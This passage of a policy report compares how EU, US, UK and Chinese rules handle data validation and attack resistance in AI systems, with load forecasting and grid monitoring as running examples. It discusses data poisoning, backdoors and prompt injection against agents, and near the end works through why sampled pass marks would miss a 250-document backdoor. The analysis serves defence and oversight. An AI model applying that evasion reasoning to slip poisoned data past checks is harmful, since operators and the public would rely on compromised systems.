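Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include that qualification, and no developer could have met its requirements with data from the open web.

Providers must also have suitable practices for managing data. These cover where the data came from, how the provider labelled and cleaned it, what it is supposed to measure, and any gaps or biases. Article 17 also requires written procedures for collecting, storing and filtering data. If a system doesn't learn from data, Article 10 applies only to the data used to test it.

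These duties cover only part of data validation. Recording where data came from is a first step in establishing its provenance, and searching for errors will catch wrong units and missing hours. But Article 10 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or deliberate tampering. A few hundred poisoned documents among millions would hardly change how representative a dataset is, so a provider could meet the statistical requirements with poisoned data. The duty to deal with poisoning comes from Article 15.

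Article 10 also doesn't cover the data a system receives in live use. Under Article 26, deployers must make sure that this data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only as far as they control it. A utility, for example, controls its own meters but has much less control over a weather supplier's forecasts.

### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

Articles 10 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. According to RTR, Austria's communications regulator, an infrastructure system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the electricity, gas, heating or water supply.

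The Commission's draft guidelines interpret this narrowly. As McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The deployer must also be a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. A utility doesn't have to tell its supplier about its status, and can instead use its purchasing documents to demand compliance with the high-risk rules.

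The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from the draft guidelines.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Forecasting energy demand or grid imbalances |
| Water | Sensing pressure in the supply; predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example given |
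| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing the controls |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

Load forecasting is outside the high-risk group because other systems handle the grid's core safety functions. The Commission concedes that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but excludes such forecasting because the link to harm is indirect. This is reasonable for accidents but less convincing for attacks, because an attacker looks for the system that is easiest to manipulate and can be used to do enough damage, whatever its intended purpose.

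It is also hard to tell which systems are high-risk. In the Commission's draft examples, one system that detects anomalies on the grid is high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions. Another is not, because a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only informs the operator's decision. Many real products could fit either description. The amended Article 6 also says that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a forecast that operators relied on without other safeguards might still qualify. The Commission was supposed to publish final guidelines by February 2026, but the examples were still in draft in September.

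Other critical sectors come under different parts of the Act. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside conformity assessment. In finance, the high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals but exempts fraud detection, so Article 15 would not apply to a bank's fraud detector, although criminals have an obvious reason to attack it. The requirements for AI in cars, trains and aircraft will come through each sector's own laws. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

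### The new timetable

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the compliance deadlines for high-risk AI systems. Stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

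Legislators gave two main reasons: standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. They argued that without these, compliance would cost far more than necessary. According to the Council of the European Union, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to adopt the AI standards, and the Commission later extended this to August 2026. Their cybersecurity standard missed the later deadline too.

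Many systems will have even longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems already in use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Retraining makes this exemption hard to apply. It changes a model's parameters and can introduce poisoned data, but it doesn't necessarily change the design. The regulation's explanation of the exemption doesn't mention retraining. A monitoring system that a grid operator bought in 2027 and retrained every month might therefore never come under Article 15, although each retraining would give an attacker another chance to poison its data.

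### The draft standard, prEN 18282

The CEN/CENELEC draft prEN 18282, dated May 2026, is meant to turn Article 15's general duty into steps that an engineer can take. Its structure closely follows the article, with separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems.

| Clause | Subject |
|---|---|
| 6–9 | The system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks |
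| 10.1 and 10.2 | Measures against data poisoning and model poisoning |
| 10.3 | Measures against adversarial examples and other evasion |
| 10.6 | Threats to generative models |
| 11.4 | Testing resistance to poisoning |
| 11.5 | Adversarial testing: choice of attacks, test design and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge |
| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria |
| 12 | Documentation |

The draft's part on the attacker's knowledge fills a gap in the Act, because a test result means little without a threat model. Clause 11.2 covers which points in a system's life trigger testing, which could help with retraining. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 doesn't name. But its clause on generative models is only about a page long, half the length of the clause on data poisoning.

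CEN/CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. The acceptance criteria are on the same page as two kinds of testing and the start of the clause on documentation, so there is hardly room for separate thresholds for medical scanners, traffic lights and grid monitors. The provider will probably still have to choose those thresholds.

The draft's third principle also lets providers replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, if they justify the change in the technical documentation. For example, a company that builds a product on someone else's language model can't retrain that model on attacks, but it could limit the product's permissions instead and explain why.

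The weakness is that the provider judges whether its own justification is adequate. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the Act involves outside assessors only in biometrics, such as face recognition. The provider of an AI system that monitors a power grid therefore assesses its own compliance, and an authority may not see the justification unless it asks for the file.

The German public enquiry on the CEN/CENELEC draft, prEN 18282, ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026, and its result doesn't appear to be public. When the enquiry began, CEN/CENELEC planned to publish the finished standard on 12 January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for late AI standards that may save time. If an enquiry has a positive result, the two bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next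 edition. If they do this for prEN 18282, the first edition could keep faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

Publishing a standard does not by itself have legal effect under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the finished standard and then decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, and that citation creates the presumption of compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the quality management standard, which has already gone through this process, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. If the cybersecurity standard appears on time and takes as long, providers will be able to rely on it by about mid-April 2027, seven and a half months before the first deadline. Another long delay would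 leave them without a harmonised cybersecurity standard as the deadline approaches, as they were in 2026.

Following the standard will be voluntary, but most providers will probably want the presumption of compliance, so the committee's choices matter almost as much as the Act's wording. Outsiders can't easily examine those choices, since the full draft costs at least €149.80 in Germany. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

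### ETSI's standard and the British code

ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, published a separate standard on AI security, EN 304 223, in January 2026 after national standards organisations had approved it. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the standard's 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to retirement. The standard addresses threats including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It applies to deep neural networks, including generative AI, so a load-forecasting model built with simpler statistics would fall outside it.

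The standard builds on a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. That code also has 13 principles, and its provisions on data are more specific than Article 10. Under the code, developers should protect training data against unauthorised access and check and clean the data they use. They should repeat those checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. If they take training data from public sources, they should record where and when they got it. The code's reason is that people usually discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

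Under the code, developers should assess the security of every model before release. Organisations that deploy a system should also test it, preferably with independent specialists. The code doesn't set a pass mark for either.

EN 304 223 doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards that would do so. A buyer can still require it in a contract. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI was working on a way to assess whether products conform to it, which would make it easier to check that a supplier has met such a requirement.

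The British code remains voluntary, and the United Kingdom has no general AI law like the EU's. techUK reported that the government planned to align the code with the ETSI standard and encourage companies to use it. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as electricity and water, to manage risks to the computer systems they depend on, but don't specify checks on training data or tests of models. British companies must follow the AI Act when they sell AI systems in the EU.

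Voluntary British guidance has become law before. A 2018 code on internet-connected consumer devices led to another ETSI standard, EN 303 645, and Parliament later made three of the code's 13 guidelines compulsory. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) reports that Australia has also based binding rules for smart devices on that standard. The three guidelines that became British law, which include a ban on universal default passwords, are easier to check than most measures against data poisoning.

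### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products with a digital connection, whether or not they use AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) reports that it takes full effect in December 2027, the same month as the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates.

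The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap when a product contains high-risk AI. A product that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covered only encryption and updates would not show that the provider had dealt with data poisoning. The AI Act's introductory text adds that the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, so a manufacturer can't ignore them by relying on the Cyber Resilience Act.

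Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also arriving late. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard to 18 November 2026. ETSI's 17 drafts cover products such as network equipment and smart devices, and several require a machine-readable list of a product's software components. For a forecasting product, such a list would include the code libraries but not the meter readings used to train the model.

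This law can still apply to a load-forecasting product that isn't high-risk under the AI Act. A supplier that sells it as software will have to keep it secure and updated. The law won't apply to a model that a utility builds for internal use, because the utility doesn't put a product on the market.

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive that member states implement through national law, regulates organisations rather than products. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, health and transport. They must manage the risks to their network and information systems through measures that include backups, supply-chain security and basic cyber hygiene. Every critical entity under the resilience directive is also subject to NIS2, so a utility with a high-risk AI system that monitors the grid will have duties under both NIS2 and the AI Act.

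The laws define risk and incidents differently. CEN/CENELEC note that the definitions of risk in NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act differ slightly from the AI Act's. Under the AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a "serious incident" only if it is both serious and irreversible, or if it causes another listed harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. A poisoned grid monitor that caused a two-hour blackout might not meet that test, but the utility would probably have to report the blackout under NIS2.

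NIS2 is probably the most important of the three laws for the utility's load-forecasting model. Its general duty to manage risk is broad enough to include data poisoning and adversarial examples, though the law mentions neither. A national authority could therefore ask the utility how it checks its training records and weather feed, even though the AI Act wouldn't require those checks.

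## What does the United States require, and of whom?

No general federal law in the United States requires private companies to validate the data their AI systems use or to make those systems resist attack. Federal policy documents name data poisoning and adversarial examples as threats, but the binding instructions apply almost entirely to government departments and their suppliers. The most detailed instructions are in a 2025 law that orders the Department of Defense to write security rules for the AI it buys. The department doesn't appear to have published those rules yet.

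An American utility that builds a load-forecasting model for its own use therefore has no duty under these measures to check its meter readings for tampering, though its sector regulator may have its own cybersecurity rules.

### The Action Plan and the Cyber Strategy

The White House set out its clearest goal for AI security in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025). Under the plan, all AI in safety-critical or homeland security applications should be robust and "secure by design", meaning that developers build in security from the start. It should also detect shifts in its own performance and "alert to potential malicious activities like data poisoning or adversarial example attacks".

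A utility could meet the first part of that goal fairly easily because it can measure its forecast errors every day. Distinguishing an attack from unusual weather would be much harder, and monitoring would reveal a backdoor only after someone had triggered it.

The plan imposed no duty on utilities or other private operators. The White House didn't define which systems were safety-critical or propose new spending. The plan built on CISA's secure-by-design initiative, which technology companies had joined voluntarily and some critics had dismissed as a pinky promise. Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, called the lack of a dedicated pillar for security and trust a fundamental blind spot. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, praised the administration for asking where government could help and otherwise getting out of the way.

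The administration took a similar approach in its seven-page Cyber Strategy for America of March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026), the administration promised to secure the whole AI technology stack, from data centres to models. It also promised to streamline cybersecurity regulation, arguing that defence shouldn't become "a costly checklist". The Biden administration's 2023 strategy had favoured mandatory requirements for critical infrastructure and more liability for makers of insecure software.

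The worry about checklists is reasonable, since a company could file a clean random sample of its training data every year and still have a backdoor in the rest. But the strategy includes no other way to find out whether an operator has checked its data at all.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, after new models had shown how quickly AI could find and exploit software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives federal agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of their own systems. It also sets up a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can find and fix software vulnerabilities together. Companies and operators take part voluntarily.

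For the most capable models, the order creates a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier version set this period at 90 days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*.

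This test measures how well a model can attack other systems, not how well it resists poisoned data or crafted inputs. A small load-forecasting model can't hack anything, so it would never be a covered frontier model, even if it were easy to fool.

A clause in the order also bars officials from reading "this section", the one on frontier models, as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* and the National Law Review (2026) both describe the clause as if it covered the whole order.

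Even on the broader reading, the clause only limits what officials can do under this order. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and regulators keep the powers that other laws give them. The government could also require data validation without requiring a licence to release a model, for example by making a power company check its weather feed. The clause is therefore better evidence of the administration's attitude than of a legal barrier to either safeguard.

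### What Congress ordered the Pentagon to do

Congress has gone further for the armed forces. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, took effect on 18 December 2025 and contains two sections on AI security, both listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers how the Department of Defense protects the AI it uses, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers the AI it acquires. The administration now calls it the Department of War, but the statute keeps the older name.

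| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| What the secretary must produce | A department-wide AI security policy | A security framework, followed by contract rules |
| Who must follow it | The department | Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department |
| Threats it names | Model tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, data leakage, supply-chain attacks, malicious code in saved model files | Data poisoning, counterfeit parts, adversarial tampering, theft or exposure of systems and data, insiders |
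| Testing and monitoring | Standards for testing, auditing and monitoring | Continuous monitoring and incident reporting |
| Deadlines | Policy by 16 June 2026; report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | Progress update by 16 June 2026; no deadline for the framework or contract rules |

Data poisoning appears by name only in section 1513, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists it under section 1512. Prompt injection appears only in section 1512, and adversarial examples appear in neither section.

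The act doesn't define the phrase "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems" in section 1513, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers adversarial examples. In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring takes it to mean that attackers deliberately compromise hardware, software, data or processes. An attacker who puts stickers on a vehicle to fool an image classifier doesn't alter the system, so a contractor could argue that this isn't tampering. It would help if the department named adversarial examples in its framework.

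Section 1513 leaves the choice of safeguards to the department. The framework must address data poisoning, but Congress didn't tell contractors to sign their data, use adversarial training or reach a given robust accuracy. The secretary has to match the requirements to the risk and to each contractor's task, so a company that only hosts a model should face different rules from the one that trained it. The strictest rules, for the most capable systems, should protect them about as well as national security systems are protected. The secretary also has to weigh the benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

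The framework covers a system's parameters, the data used to develop it and the software used to evaluate it. This scope may prove more important than the list of threats, since few buyers of AI can examine so much of a supplier's work. If the department bought a load-forecasting model for a military base, it could set rules for the supplier's archive of meter readings as well as the finished product.

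Supporters of section 1513 hope it will also affect the civilian market. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, argues that purchasing rules give vendors a reason to protect their products against poisoning and theft. A civilian effect is most plausible for general language models, because a developer that cleans its training data for a military customer can sell the same model to a hospital. It is less plausible for a small firm that sells forecasting software only to utilities.

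Other parts of the act deal with related risks. Section 1532 bans the department from using AI from certain companies and countries, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, unless the secretary grants a waiver. This reduces the risk that a hostile supplier has planted a backdoor, but an American developer can still train on poisoned text from the public web. Section 1533 sets up a team to write standards for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states.

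### The certification scheme is on hold

Section 1513 requires the department to build its framework, as far as feasible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, defence contractors show that they protect the non-public government information they handle. Depending on how sensitive the information is, they assess themselves or are assessed by an outside body or the government.

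CMMC is an awkward base for rules on data poisoning because it is designed to keep information from leaking, while a poisoning attack corrupts information that may be entirely public. A developer that trains a model on web pages might hold little sensitive government information and so have few duties under CMMC, even though its model could be highly vulnerable to poisoning. To apply section 1513 properly, the department would have to add requirements and change which companies they apply to.

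The scheme's independent checks are also on hold. From 10 November 2026, contractors with more sensitive information would have needed certification from an outside assessor for many new contracts. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), the department suspended this phase of the scheme on 13 July, saying compliance costs were driving companies out of defence work. On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments. The pause was still in force when contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

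Contractors still have to protect the Pentagon's information and assess their own compliance. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's promise to focus on "tangible cyber hygiene rather than administrative overhead" while it reviews CMMC. The Pentagon also plans some government-led assessments.

The suspension doesn't repeal section 1513. The secretary can still amend the department's acquisition rules or "take other similar action", and programme managers can still ask for extra security measures in individual contracts, according to the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). But if the new rules relied on CMMC as it now stands, most contractors would be judging their own defences against poisoning, which is harder than checking whether their laptops are encrypted. A contractor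 with a backdoored model might honestly report that it had found nothing.

### Missing documents and the next defence bill

The policy, the framework and the report don't appear to be public, and contractors can't follow the framework until they see it. In August 2026 the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still to come. The act requires the secretary to send the report to two congressional committees but doesn't require publication, so the department may have met the deadline without outsiders knowing.

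The contract rules will probably take longer. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, provisions that depend on new acquisition rules sometimes take two to four years or more to take effect. Two to four years from the act's passage would be between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. CMMC grew out of the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the department finished the rules only in autumn 2025.

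The defence act for fiscal year 2027 could add to these duties, but in mid-October it was still two separate bills. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the bill the full House passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill.

The House bill would create a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. The bill also includes a framework for approving and deploying AI models more quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's bill would set up a department-wide system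 for using AI agents and standardise how the military services manage cybersecurity risk.

None of these provisions would directly require data validation or adversarial training. The incident programme could still be useful, because there is little public evidence on how often anyone attacks AI systems in these ways. The plans for faster approval and more agents could increase the risk, since attackers can easily target an agent through the outside messages it reads.

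### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so anyone looking for the latest federal guidance now has to search for the new terms. Agencies don't have to change earlier documents, according to the text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still using "AI".

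The order uses "superintelligence" to mean whatever the existing statutory definition of AI covers, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, whereas researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. A load-forecasting model is therefore "predictive SI" in current federal language. The change doesn't affect the scope of any duty for now, but the order also requires officials to propose a new statutory definition, which could be broader or narrower.

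### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST is working on two sets of guidance that could supply the technical detail missing from the policy documents. Both are unfinished and voluntary.

The first is the draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 (Megas et al.), which is based on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The framework organises security work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile applies these functions to three areas, which are securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

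The profile recommends outcomes and is meant to be technology-neutral, so it is unlikely to specify adversarial training or a particular robust accuracy for utilities.

The comment period on the draft closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the renamed project page, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The second set of guidance, the control overlays, is closer to what an engineer needs. Federal agencies must protect their own systems using SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular situation. NIST (2026) published an outline of the first AI overlay, which covers predictive models. The outline includes two examples, a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and one that screens job applicants. The method is to take each attack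 in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and find controls that address it.

Several of the controls that NIST is considering resemble the safeguards a utility might use for its load-forecasting model.

| Control under consideration | How a utility might apply it |
|---|---|
| Restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats | Accept weather data only from named suppliers, in an agreed format |
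| Provenance | Record where meter readings and purchased models came from |
| Software and information integrity | Detect unauthorised changes to the archive or the model file |
| Threat modelling by the developer | State which data an attacker might control, and by how much |
| Penetration testing | Attack the forecasting system before and during use |
| Fail-safe procedures | Switch to a simpler forecast when the main one looks wrong |

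NIST wrote most of these controls with ordinary software in mind. Input validation, for example, would normally reject a temperature of 400 degrees but not a false reading two degrees too high. A penetration tester normally looks for a way into a network and wouldn't search for weather data that misleads the model unless the overlay required it. The overlay's value will therefore depend on how far NIST adapts the controls' wording.

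Adversarial training isn't among the candidate controls, but NIST calls the list incomplete and has asked reviewers whether the catalogue needs new controls. The first overlay is for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models, and NIST plans a separate volume for the developers who train them.

The schedule appears to have slipped. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the January outline as the latest document. NIST hopes to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it has the resources.

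NIST says organisations will be free to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. The outline assumes they already have the controls that federal agencies use for systems of moderate importance. A large power company may have similar controls, but many small water utilities probably don't and would need to do a lot of ordinary security work before the overlay was much use to them.

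### CISA's directives and strategy

CISA can issue binding operational directives only to civilian federal agencies. In June 2026, Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) reported that CISA was expected to order agencies to secure their large language models. But in Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026), acting director Nick Andersen was already describing an AI directive that would ask agencies to fix the riskiest software flaws first, instead of rushing to install every patch.

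That is sensible when AI tools are finding flaws faster than people can fix them, but it updates ordinary cyber hygiene and doesn't address poisoned data or crafted inputs.

In October, CISA published a strategy for the years to 2030. Under the strategy, it will lead national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, including "superintelligence" and quantum computing, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026). It will also work with infrastructure operators on supply-chain integrity and on detecting anomalies in operational technology. Both efforts could help protect the sensor data that AI models learn from, though neither is specifically about AI.

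ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) reports that Andersen has named securing AI models as one of three areas in which CISA will be active. But CISA's 2030 strategy contains little on emerging technologies such as AI, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, cited in The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). CISA has promised an implementation plan within 180 days, by late April 2027, which may add detail. Until then, its most useful advice on data validation remains the allied guidance on AI data that it helped to write in 2025, which operators are not required to follow.

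Federal agencies may get more direction from their own security chiefs. MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports that in October the council of federal chief information security officers set up a working group on AI security governance.

### State laws

The best-known state AI laws don't require data validation or adversarial training either, although some come close. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model parameters from theft and unauthorised changes. This covers tampering with a finished model but not planting documents in its training data.

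California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether they cleaned it. This gives buyers a rough idea of where the data came from. But the law only requires disclosure, so a developer that had done no cleaning could comply by saying so.

Texas's 2025 AI law, HB 149, encourages adversarial testing but does not require it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through such testing or if it substantially follows NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework. A narrower state law, perhaps one for a single sector, may go further than any of these three.

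The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed restricting AI funding for states with burdensome rules, but did not make clear which rules those were. In December 2025, President Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House proposed a national legislative framework.

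An executive order can't repeal a state law, which remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Since the main state laws don't require data validation or adversarial training, the federal campaign has little to remove in this area. It is more likely to affect future laws, because a state that wanted to require poisoning checks would have to expect a lawsuit or a loss of funding.

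States can more safely set requirements for AI through their own purchasing. Under the December order, officials may not propose overriding state laws on how state governments buy and use AI, so a state could still refuse to buy a model for its public hospitals unless the supplier documented where the training data came from and how the model had performed under attack.

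## Should a rule name a method, set a number or require a process?

A state that wants its public hospitals to buy only well-tested AI has to decide what to write in the contract. It could name a method, such as adversarial training, or set a number, such as a pass rate for training data. It could require suppliers to work out who might attack the system and to justify their defences. Or it could publish advice and let the hospitals choose.

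Rules that name a method or set a number are the easiest to check, but a supplier can often comply with them without making its system harder to attack. A rule that requires suppliers to justify their choices suits more kinds of system, as long as the supplier isn't the only one who decides which attacks to consider.

### China's pass marks

Unlike the European Union and the United States, China sets numerical requirements for training data. Most of these requirements come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. These companies assess their own data and models, or hire an outside body to do it, and submit a report when they register the service.

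| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of data, before and after collection | None stated | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" information |
| The whole training set, by hand | 4,000 random items | 96% clean |
| The whole training set, with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions for each of three checking methods | 90% clean |
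| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

An item is clean if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. Data poisoning isn't on the list, though planted medical misinformation might count as "false and harmful information".

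The committee wrote these rules chiefly to screen content. The Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean safety or security. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), a translation of a draft companion standard, carries a note that safety in this sense includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

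Fixed numbers work well for content screening. A training set with 3.5% bad items will pass a test of 4,000 random items about 96% of the time, while one with 4.5% will pass only about 7% of the time, so an inspector who repeats the test will usually get the same result. A company also knows when it has done enough, and a start-up doesn't need a lawyer to interpret a word like "appropriate". Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the document, so large companies presumably found the numbers achievable.

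The same numbers are almost useless against a backdoor. In a set of one billion documents, the hand-checked sample would probably contain none of the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The 10% sample would contain about 25 of them among its 100 million documents, with a negligible chance of missing them all. But the keyword lists and classifiers are designed to find the 31 risks, so they would probably pass all 25. Even if they flagged every one, 25 bad documents in 100 million is far below the 2% that the company may leave in. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the pass mark limits the proportion of bad documents, and that would stay about the same.

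A company can also treat a pass mark as a substitute for the duty it is meant to measure. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 tells companies to filter out all illegal and unhealthy information, but a company that has reached the 96% and 98% pass marks has little reason to keep filtering.

The rules are more flexible than they appear in the table. A company that misses a requirement can explain how another measure achieves the same effect and supply proof. At least three responsible people must sign an in-house assessment, including the company's legal representative, although one person may sign in two capacities. The signatures would be just as useful in a system without pass marks, because they make it harder for managers to claim later that nobody approved the decision.

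The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed in November 2025 with a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). According to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, it largely repeats the earlier document and ranks above it, but is a recommended standard and not legally binding. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

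The new standard keeps the 5% limit for each source and the 90% pass mark for answers, and it addresses sabotage more directly. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning the model or making it unlearn the behaviour, and monitor inputs for adversarial attacks. The clause on backdoors gives no detection rate, frequency or method. Chinese regulators therefore set a number for the share of bad content but required a process for backdoors, which they can't count. That was probably the right choice, because backdoor detectors perform unevenly.

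### Compliance programmes and compulsory tests

Marcus Comiter made an early American case for binding rules in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. Comiter proposed "AI security compliance" programmes that each sector's regulator would run. Compliance would be compulsory for government systems, for suppliers that sell AI to the government and for private uses where an attack could do serious damage to society. Other users could join voluntarily.

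An organisation in such a programme would first ask whether AI suits the task, given how easily someone could attack it and what would happen if they succeeded. It would then protect its data and models and plan how to respond to an attack. Comiter argued that the weaknesses are inherent in current AI methods, so users can't rely on a patch and should make these decisions before they depend on the system.

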